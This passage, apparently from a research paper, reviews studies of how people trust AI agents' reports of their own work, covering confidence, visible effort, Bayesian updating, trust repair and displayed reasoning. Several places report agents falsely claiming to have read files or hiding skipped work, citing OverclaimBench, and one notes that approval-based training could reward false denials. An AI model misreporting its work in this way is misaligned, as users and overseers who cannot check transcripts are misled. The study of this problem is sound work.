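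Truth-default theory applies to both factual claims and reports of actions, so it predicts a difference in how readily people doubt them only if one triggers suspicion more often. False factual claims probably do, for the reason already given. Levine adds in *Deception and Deception Detection* that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, and rarely from the speaker's manner. When an AI tool falsely says it has read a file, the evidence is in a transcript that the user seldom sees.

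A suspicious user might ask the agent whether it really read everything, but asking may not help. In research on human speakers, Levine describes a "probing effect", in which merely questioning a speaker makes people more inclined to believe the answer but no more accurate at judging it, although well-chosen questions can help. It would be useful to know whether the same happens when people question an agent.

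Sperber and colleagues reject the idea that people believe what they are told by default. They ask how people could recognise when to be suspicious if they weren't already on the lookout, and compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but keep half an eye on where they are going. They also criticise a well-known experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues for using statements that participants had no reason to care about. Participants learned supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those the experimenters distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", this automatic acceptance disappeared.

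If vigilance rises with the stakes, users should look harder at a report on which a lot depends, but they would still have little evidence to judge it by when it concerns an action they did not see. The hypothesis therefore doesn't depend on which side is right. Testing it probably wouldn't settle the dispute either. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival theory, that people reason in a roughly Bayesian way from whatever information they have, and finds that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

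*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that much of speakers' honesty results from listeners' vigilance. If so, the habits of trust that people formed with speakers who risked being caught lying may mislead them when they deal with AI agents. A model trained with an easily fooled grader is under no such pressure to be honest.

People also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, Tenney calls one version of this the presumption of calibration. Without evidence to the contrary, people presume that speakers are good judges of what they do and don't know, so they find confident speakers persuasive. Evidence of the speaker's record overrides the presumption. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about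 it. An agent that says it read every file "in full" should therefore be persuasive until someone discovers that it didn't, and then lose more credibility than a hesitant one.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied how people respond to advice when finding out whether it is accurate costs something. They had 377 people, mostly students, estimate strangers' weights from five photographs and then revise each estimate after hearing from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either confident or hesitant, and either always right or always wrong. When participants learned for free how accurate the advice had been, they moved on average 82% of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 53% towards an inaccurate one's. Without feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no difference but confidence did. Participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's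 figure and 60% towards a hesitant one's.

A third group could win at most two lottery tickets on each photograph and could buy the feedback for one. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. The adviser's confidence made people less likely to look for the evidence that would have shown it was misplaced. The advisers were supposedly human and the advice was factual, so the experiment does not show that reports of actions are harder to doubt than statements of fact. But it suggests that people may also fail to check other confident statements when checking is hard, and agents' reports of long tasks are often confident and hard to check.

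### Status messages and visible work

Bugs aside, a word processor displays "Saved" only after it has saved the file, because a programmer placed the message after the instruction that writes the file. An agent can generate the same word whether or not the file exists. People have used ordinary software for decades and may carry over their habit of believing it to agents. This is a conjecture, and its closest support is the contrast Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw between designed displays and text that an agent writes about itself. If it is right, users should believe a false report more readily when it looks like a status message, with a green tick and a file name, than when it is a chatty sentence. The habit would apply especially to reports of actions, because ordinary software mostly reports on its own operations and makes few claims about anything else.

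Visible effort may add to the effect. For *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a mock travel website and varied what customers saw while they waited. Some saw a changing list of the sites it was searching, and others saw only a progress bar. Both groups got the same flights, but those who saw the list valued the service more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. In a second experiment, people tried one site that answered at once and another that took a minute. When the slow site displayed its work, 63% preferred it, compared with 23% when it displayed only a progress bar. The researchers attribute these results to customers' gratitude for the apparent effort, which leads them to rate the service more highly.

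Valuing a service is different from believing that it did the work. Two of the experiments came closer to measuring belief by also asking how many sites the service had searched. People who waited 30 seconds in front of a progress bar guessed 21 on average, excluding guesses above 100. The average was 53 among people who waited just as long but first saw a message that the service was preparing to search 100 sites, with a list of names. When the results came at once, the message made no clear difference. So a statement about work seems to have been more convincing when a delay followed it. An agent that runs for ten minutes and then reports having read 240 files also combines a delay with a statement about work.

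In the other experiment, people who saw results from 3 sites guessed that the service had searched about 7, and people who saw results from 36 guessed about 13. Their guesses about how much work the service had done only loosely followed how much it showed them.

Visible effort can also lower users' opinion of a service. On a mock dating website, people valued the service less when a 15-second display of diligent searching ended in an unattractive match than when the same match appeared at once. Users might likewise value an agent less if it displays its work and then delivers something obviously bad. A review that misses an error in an unread file doesn't look bad, so it would still benefit from the visible effort.

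### How much the word "done" should raise belief

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a user ought to have after an agent reports success. Let *p* be the chance that the agent finishes a task of this kind, *a* the chance that it says "done" when it has finished, and *b* the chance that it says "done" when it has failed. Then

P(finished, given "done") = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose an agent finishes 90% of its tasks and always says "done" when it does. In 1,000 tasks, it finishes 900 and fails 100. If it also says "done" in 80% of its failures, 900 of its 980 claims of success are true, or about 92%. Hearing "done" then raises the user's belief that a task was finished by only two percentage points, from 90% to 92%. If the agent says "done" in 10% of its failures, 900 of 910 claims are true, or about 99%.

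| Chance of finishing, before any report | After "done", if the agent says it in 80% of failures | After "done", if the agent says it in 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 56% | 91% |
| 30% | 35% | 81% |

A user who reads "done" as they would read "Saved" in effect sets *b* close to zero and is nearly certain every time that the task was finished. With the less candid agent, that confidence is too high by about 8 percentage points on tasks the agent usually finishes, and by 65 points on tasks it finishes 30% of the time. Believing every report does little harm on easy tasks, and people may form the habit there. The file reviewers in OverclaimBench, which completed about a third of their tasks and disguised most of their failures, were close to the worst case in the table.

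The same reasoning shows how much a user's own knowledge helps. Suppose 90% of an assistant's factual claims are true, and it states true and false ones with equal confidence, so its confidence doesn't help the user tell them apart. Suppose also that half of the false claims seem odd to the user, who therefore questions them, compared with 5% of the true ones. When a claim doesn't seem odd, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, which raises the user's belief in it from 90% to about 94%. But true and false reports about files the user has never seen look equally normal, so a report's seeming normal is no evidence that it is true.

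### The cost of checking

The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for all action reports. A developer who runs the code finds out at once that it doesn't work, and a customer whose parcel never arrives learns that something went wrong with the order. Many false facts, on the other hand, are never checked. Jones and colleagues note that the outcome of financial or dietary advice may come too late to teach the user much, that a failed job application can have many causes, and that some historical and political questions are never settled.

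Perhaps, then, the kind of statement matters less than how much effort it takes to check. A check is worth making when the effort is smaller than the chance that the statement is false multiplied by the loss from wrongly believing it. For the agent that succeeds 90% of the time and says "done" in 80% of its failures, a reliable check is worth making if the effort is less than about 8% of that loss. For the more candid agent, the limit is about 1%. Without a transcript, a user checking an agent's claim to have read 240 proofs might have to read many of them, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

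| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action report | "I booked the 9:40 flight" | "I read all 240 proofs" |
| Factual claim | "The museum opens at ten" | "The proof of Lemma 93 is sound" |

An experiment could vary both the kind of statement (a factual claim or a report of an action) and how hard it is to check. If the difficulty of checking explains the whole difference in doubt, users should doubt both kinds equally often when they are equally hard to check and the stakes are the same. If users still doubt action reports less, something else also contributes, such as the habit of believing status messages or the impression that visible effort makes.

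The weight-guessing experiment supports the idea that cost strongly affects whether people check, since fewer than half of the participants bought feedback even once when it had a price. But it also suggests that cost isn't the only factor, because at the same price people checked confident advisers less than hesitant ones. People have to feel some doubt before they consider checking, and a false fact can raise that doubt without any checking, by clashing with something they know.

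The hypothesis is most plausible for reports about how an agent worked, such as which files it read or whether it ran the tests before finishing. Running the code may show that it works today, but not whether the agent tested it. Good results can make a false account of the method more convincing, because people tend to infer a sound process from good performance. How long it takes to check such an account also depends on the interface. If the program running the agent displayed its own list of the files the agent had opened, a user could check "I read all 240 proofs" in a few seconds, far faster than anyone could check whether a single proof was sound.

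## Experiments on how users form and revise trust

A user who can't check an agent's report has to rely on what they already believe about the agent. Researchers have studied how people form such beliefs, carry them from one task to another and change them after an error. Nearly all of these experiments concern answers to questions or robots' mistakes, so applying the findings to false reports of work takes some inference.

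### First expectations

People form expectations of an AI tool before they see it work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 US adults to rate how likely an assistant was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100, before they started each of three kinds of task. Ratings were about 8 points higher for each extra point participants had scored on a five-point questionnaire scale of general readiness to trust automation. People who scored higher on AI literacy also expected slightly more of the assistant.

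Once a tool has answered, users can go by its wording, but this is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer, which users normally don't see.

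The models assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations judged the right answer more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about reliability in the models' internal probabilities. People who thought they knew a topic well were no better at this than people who didn't.

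Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, but this result depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, which limited its accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Someone used to a model that does better on ordinary questions would naturally overestimate its accuracy here. This objection applies less to participants' failure to tell right answers from wrong ones, because that doesn't depend on how many answers were right.

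In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer when the wording expressed doubt. They were more confident with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident with a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's stated confidence. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, a difference too small to mean much.

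Agents' reports of long jobs are often similarly detailed, such as Claude Fable 5's list of the source code it claimed to have read. If length makes reports of actions more convincing, as it does with factual answers, such a list makes users more likely to believe the claim whether or not it is true. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### From one task to another

After stating their expectations, participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues worked with the same simulated assistant on three jobs in random order. They looked for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of a job's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely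 the assistant was to get the next one right.

Participants who estimated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. With those earlier estimates held constant, their starting expectations for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the assistant's actual accuracy differed by 60 points.

The carry-over may occur because experience with one task changes what people expect of the next, or because some people expect more of AI throughout. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. That comparison probably understates the effect, because a person's expectation at the start of the second task also influences their belief at the end of it. The assistant's actual accuracy provides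 better evidence, since the order of the tasks was random. Having just used the assistant on a task where it was right 90% of the time, rather than 30%, raised expectations for the next task by about 5 points. So experience does seem to carry over, but the effect is perhaps much smaller than the headline figure.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with one assistant, and a system that is good at one kind of task is often good at others. A general expectation misleads users when the tool's abilities are more uneven than they assume.

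Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind to answer and expects this assistant to be right 60% of the time on every kind, which is its true average. A user who would get half of them right alone would think it best to hand over all 30, and the assistant would get 18 right. Keeping the grammar questions would have raised the total to 20. A user with the same expectation who would get 70% right alone would see no reason to hand over any, and would get 21 right. Handing over only the picture questions would have raised that total to 23. Although the expectation is correct on average, the first user loses two correct answers by overtrusting the assistant on grammar, and the second loses two by undertrusting it on pictures.

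Reliability may differ even more between an AI tool's factual answers and its reports of its own work. In OverclaimBench, only 37% of the reports that mentioned no gaps were true.

### How fast people revise their beliefs

Biswas and colleagues also measured how much participants changed their beliefs after each right or wrong answer, and compared this with Bayes' rule. The calculation treats a starting belief as if it rested on a certain number of earlier answers. Someone might start by expecting 60% of answers to be right and give this belief the weight of ten answers, six right and four wrong. One more wrong answer makes six right out of eleven, so the belief should fall to about 55%. The researchers worked out the weight for each participant by asking in advance what they would believe after a right answer and after a wrong one.

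On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires, so the person in the example would have stopped at about 57%. Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement. If people answer the advance questions carelessly, the calculated step is partly noise, and their real steps will match it less well.

Slow revision matters more for reports of work, because users seldom find out whether a report was true. A user might expect 90% of an agent's reports to be true, as firmly as if they had already checked ten, when the real figure is 37%. Even if this user followed Bayes' rule exactly, they would have to check about 31 more reports before they expected fewer than half to be true, and if they checked none, they would have no evidence for revising their belief.

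In the experiment, the odds that participants let the assistant answer were about 20% higher when their belief in it was 10 points higher, and lower when they were more confident in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people delegate according to their beliefs about an AI system more than according to its actual performance. The experiment is good evidence that belief matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than performance. At the same level of belief, the odds of handing over a picture question were still about three times the odds for a grammar question, and the assistant was better at pictures. Because the assistant had only one level of accuracy on each task, the experiment can't show whether participants were responding to its performance or, for example, found the picture questions harder to answer themselves.

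### After an error

The experiment on the three tasks counted every wrong answer equally, but users may consider some errors worse than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people played either a military operator or a moderator protecting teenagers on social media, and reviewed 14 images with a simulated classifier. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was serious or minor. Participants saw the correct label after each image and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

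| Severity group | No error | Error on the first image | Error at a random point | Error on the last image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

A minor error made almost no difference to trust, no matter when it occurred. After a serious error on the last image, trust was 0.68 points lower than in the matching group that saw no error. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

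Some of these differences are noise, since even the two groups that saw no errors differed by 0.14. When the researchers left those groups out, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that late errors hurt more when they were serious was weaker (p = 0.08).

In Freel and colleagues' study, a late, serious error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role. Because only the drop in the military role was statistically significant, they also suggest that this role made people less forgiving, but their overall analysis found no clear sign that the role changed the effect.

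Freel and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment with social robots by van Waveren, Carter and Leite as suggesting that trust falls by a similar amount after any error people notice, however serious. They present their own results as evidence against this view. The difference may come from how people learned about the errors. Sample feedback in Freel and colleagues' paper described the mistake to the participant as "a very minor misclassification". A user who finds a mistake alone gets no such reassurance and may suspect worse ones. Findings on timing also conflict. In a robot study by Rossi and others, severe errors damaged trust more at the start than at the end.

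Users may not discover a false report of work until weeks after the agent makes it. A user may learn in June that an agent never read the files it claimed to have reviewed in April, after accepting many other reports in between. If trust depends on how recently the user learned of an error, the late discovery should damage trust, and more so if the user has already acted on the review. The image experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants learned of every mistake immediately.

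### Competence and integrity

How much one failure lowers trust also depends on what people think it reveals. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) distinguish failures of competence, where someone lacks the skills for a job, from failures of integrity, where someone breaks principles that others find acceptable.

The paper draws on earlier research to explain why people weigh evidence of skill and honesty differently. Because a skilled person can have a bad day but an unskilled one can't perform brilliantly, people take a single success as good evidence of skill and make allowances for a single failure. With honesty, a single failure counts for more. A dishonest person may behave honestly when someone is watching or when it pays, but people assume that an honest person never cheats. They therefore take a single dishonest act as good evidence of bad character,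 and later honest acts do little to change their minds. In the paper's examples, people see someone who hits one home run as a home-run hitter despite later strikeouts, and someone who steals once from the company as an embezzler despite months without another theft.

This affects which response works best after an accusation. Someone who apologizes admits guilt but also expresses regret, which suggests they will do better. Someone who denies the accusation may get the benefit of the doubt, but offers no prospect of improvement. In two experiments on people, Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial did when it concerned integrity. Admitting to one lapse of skill does little harm because people don't read much into it, but they weigh dishonesty most heavily, and admitting to it confirms it.

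Fuoli's *Denial outperforms apology* reports that later experiments have consistently agreed. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested silence in two countries and found it a poor response to accusations of either dishonesty or incompetence, since it neither answers a charge of dishonesty nor promises better work.

A denial is risky if the truth may come out. Kim and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt appeared later, people who had apologised recovered more trust than people who had denied their guilt. For an AI agent, the transcript could provide that evidence. A false denial would help an agent keep trust only among users who never see the transcript, but most users never see it. If those users regard false reports as dishonest, an agent that admits to one may lose more trust than an agent that insists it read every file. Training a model on users'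 approval could then reward false denials.

### Which kind of failure users see in a false report

A wrong fact usually looks like a failure of competence, because anyone can be misinformed. A false report of work is harder to classify as a failure of competence or of integrity. The agent's transcript included its tool calls, so it is hard to excuse the report as ignorance, and a person who claimed to have read 240 files after opening one would be called a liar. But a user who agrees with Marcus that language models have no intentions may see only a malfunction. Fuoli describes an integrity violation as a deliberate abuse of trust for personal gain, and it isn't obvious what an agent gains from a false report.

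In no known experiment have researchers asked users whether they see a false report as incompetence or dishonesty, but users should behave differently depending on which they see. Users who see incompetence should forgive one false report fairly easily and regain trust after a run of accurate ones. They might also confine their doubts to long jobs, or to the kind of task that went wrong. Users who see dishonesty should lose much more trust after one false report, and might also start to doubt the agent's factual answers. They might also blame the developer for releasing such a product, which in Lee and See's terms would damage trust in the tool's purpose.

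Research on robots suggests that people can apply the idea of integrity to machines. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which different explanations followed a robot's failure. Trust recovered most when the explanation blamed outside factors and least when it blamed a lack of integrity.

Robots don't always do better by shifting the blame, however. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, which sometimes worked worse than no response. How human the machine seems may partly explain the conflicting results. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed their circumstances. An assistant that chats in the first person is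 probably closer to the human-like kind, but a coding agent that prints a list of completed steps may not be.

### Repairing trust in AI assistants

Ashktorab and colleagues also ran one of the few recent experiments on how people respond to apologies from chatbots built on language models. They showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a user pointed it out, and the chatbot apologised and corrected itself. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. Some were a bare "I'm sorry", some expressed sympathy and some explained how the mistake had happened.

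Participants generally preferred apologies that gave an explanation. They favoured sympathetic apologies when the chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers to Alice, and showed no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The invented citation is the most relevant of the three mistakes here, because giving a reference implies having found it, which makes inventing one the closest to a false report of work.

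Participants chose the better of two apologies, but the experiment didn't measure whether they would trust the chatbot again. They were also watching someone else's conversation, in which every correction succeeded and Alice always ended up satisfied. The scripts also avoided a difficulty with apologies for false reports of work. If an agent admits that it opened only one file and explains that it had meant to sample the rest, the explanation is another claim about its own conduct, and without the transcript the user can't check it any better than the original claim.

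Studies of robots have measured trust after a failure more directly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and ranks an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective ways to repair trust. People also trusted a robot more if it tried to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing. But *When Robots Say No* reports mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and notes that they did not fully restore trust after repeated failures.

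According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises all repair less trust as failures accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that offered a simpler repair. Likewise, an agent that promises to read every file next time and then stops early again will lose more trust than if it had offered a simpler repair.

Repairing trust isn't always good for users. If an apology restores trust but the agent's reports remain as unreliable as before, the user moves towards overtrust. Ideally, a user who discovers an overclaim would trust the agent's reports about its work less and keep trusting its factual answers as far as they deserve. If expectations spread from one task to another, users may instead doubt both, or let an apology restore their trust in both.

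### Minutes in the laboratory and months of use

Participants in the three-task experiment saw the correct answer 30 times in a row, whereas feedback on an agent's reports may be rare and late in ordinary use. Ten rounds per task are also too few to show where beliefs would settle. Over a year of regular feedback, people who revise their beliefs at half the proper speed might still become well calibrated, or they might form an opinion and then stop paying attention to the feedback.

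The image experiment took about 14 minutes and collected trust ratings at the end, so it can't show whether the effect of a bad final error would last until the next morning. Its participants also couldn't stop using the tool, as dissatisfied users often do. Over months, people who lose trust may leave, so those who remain look more trusting even if none of them has changed their mind.

The simulated assistants also kept to a fixed script, whereas developers replace the model behind a real assistant, sometimes several times a year. A user's experience with the old model may then be a poor guide to the new one, which makes being slow to revise trust more harmful. Records of real use can cover a long enough period to show whether people supervise an agent less as they gain experience.

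## Experiments on showing users the system's reasoning and steps

Many interfaces now show the model's reasoning, links to sources, a plan or a list of completed steps along with the answer or closing message, in the hope that users will judge the result better. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because a display that raises both equally has only made the tool more persuasive.

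### Reasoning shown beside an answer

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 shows users this text in full, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. Developers introduced this reasoning to improve answers, and it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users who read it as a record of the model's thinking are treating it much like an action report, and it is just as hard for them to check.

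Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied whether showing an AI's reasoning changes how people use information that only they have. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) had the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for "personality fit", and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. This rating carried the most weight in the formula that set the right answers, so participants had good reason to overrule the AI. They made each decision alone, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

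One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third group saw three lines.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra private rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the private rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

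Participants agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew it lacked the most important rating. The long version persuaded them no more than the brief one, whereas participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were more confident in longer explanations. The reasoning also appeared word by word, so it may have persuaded participants partly by showing effort, as in the labor illusion.

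Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people use less of their own knowledge. The smaller gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With the first 20 candidates, where the AI was the better judge, reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate by leading them to follow the AI more, so they had less room to improve later. The agreement rates don't have this problem, but they show that people who saw reasoning overruled the AI only a little less often than the others. In every group, people used the private rating to overrule the AI and became much more accurate.

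*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. High-school graduates judged R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

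| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper's other accuracy figures imply slightly different results, with people accepting about 53% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 55% when they saw the full reasoning. The shares for one-sided and two-sided explanations are again 58% and 47%. Full reasoning therefore led people to accept slightly more or slightly fewer wrong answers than the answer alone, depending on which figures one uses, and there is no sign of a real difference.

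The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, it was highest when people saw the answer alone, although the researchers write that adding reasoning significantly increased it. With the answer alone, people accepted about 54 wrong answers for every 60 right ones (47% wrong), compared with 54 for every 75 (42% wrong) with the full reasoning. The reasoning lowered false trust because it led people to accept more right answers, and they rejected no more of the wrong ones.

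People who saw the two-sided arguments and people who saw the full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%. The two-sided arguments differed only in that people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. Yet the researchers also call them the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

That advantage may be due to chance. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people. The judgements aren't independent, but even if they were, the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with both a large benefit from two-sided arguments and none. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the full reasoning is just outside the margin by the same rough test, but one such result is not surprising among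 this many comparisons.

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full reasoning displays had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, knowing only the question and R1's answer, so they couldn't describe how R1 had worked. Participants still found them the most informative about R1's process. If people can't distinguish an account of a process from a plausible story written later, they will probably also have trouble judging an agent's account of its own work.

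### Errors in the reasoning itself

Displayed reasoning can expose a wrong answer only if readers notice the errors in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in an AI's reasoning about moral questions. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short scenario, the AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The planted errors were omissions of a necessary premise or step, contradictions of something else in the reasoning, and fabricated details found in neither the picture nor the scenario. The researchers asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict and would trust the system with similar verdicts.

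| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants missed six in ten omissions, although the researchers had just asked them to look for errors. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that models produced without any tampering. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a fabrication by looking at the picture, but has to work out independently that a step is missing. This is even harder with an agent's report. When GPT-5.6-terra didn't mention the 85 modules it had never opened, the user could not have learned from the message that it had skipped them.

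Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", lowered the odds of a participant reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It didn't clearly change agreement or trust. The estimate includes reasoning with no planted error, so confident wording may have made people less ready to report any error, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Either way, they would report fewer real errors. The result resembles that of the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, in which people were less likely to pay for feedback on a confident adviser.

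People who agreed with the system's verdict tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that people who like a conclusion don't examine the reasoning behind it. But participants answered the question about errors first, so some may have disagreed with the verdict because they had found an error.

The layout of the reasoning also matters, and users' preferences seem a poor guide to which layout works. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats for GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The formats included a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its solution, and a problem divided into smaller ones. All the answers were correct, but the researchers had planted a single error in some of the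 reasoning.

People preferred the plans and the divided problems, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged sound reasoning as wrong. They also reported high trust but little willingness to check. The sample is small for six formats, and the researchers planted errors in the factual problems in only two of the formats, so the comparison of error finding rests mostly on arithmetic and logic. Still, a company that chose its display by asking users which they liked best could well end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

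### Explanations and links to sources

Users can check an answer against a linked source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search the internet themselves, and they never learned which answers were right.

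| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. These acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the displays can still be compared. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

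Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When participants opened a link beside a wrong answer, they answered the question correctly only 37% of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When there were links but they didn't open any, they were correct 24% of the time. Some of that difference may exist because more careful people open links.

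Links also made people more confident in wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants rated their confidence at 4.92 out of 7 if they saw the answer alone and 5.43 if they saw it with links. Some wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, or that missing sources were a red flag. Kim and colleagues point out that broken or irrelevant links could therefore do harm, but they didn't test any.

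Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. With only three contradictory explanations, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, by contrast, 69% of people reported a contradiction. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the different results is that Park and colleagues had asked people to look for an error.

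Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its explanations, at least partly, as a description of how it had found the answer. One said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source. Such a reader also treats a link as a report of what the system did. Opening the page can confirm the fact, but it can't confirm that the system read the page.

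### Steps that look reasonable

When an AI system carries out a task rather than answering a question, the user has to judge a series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

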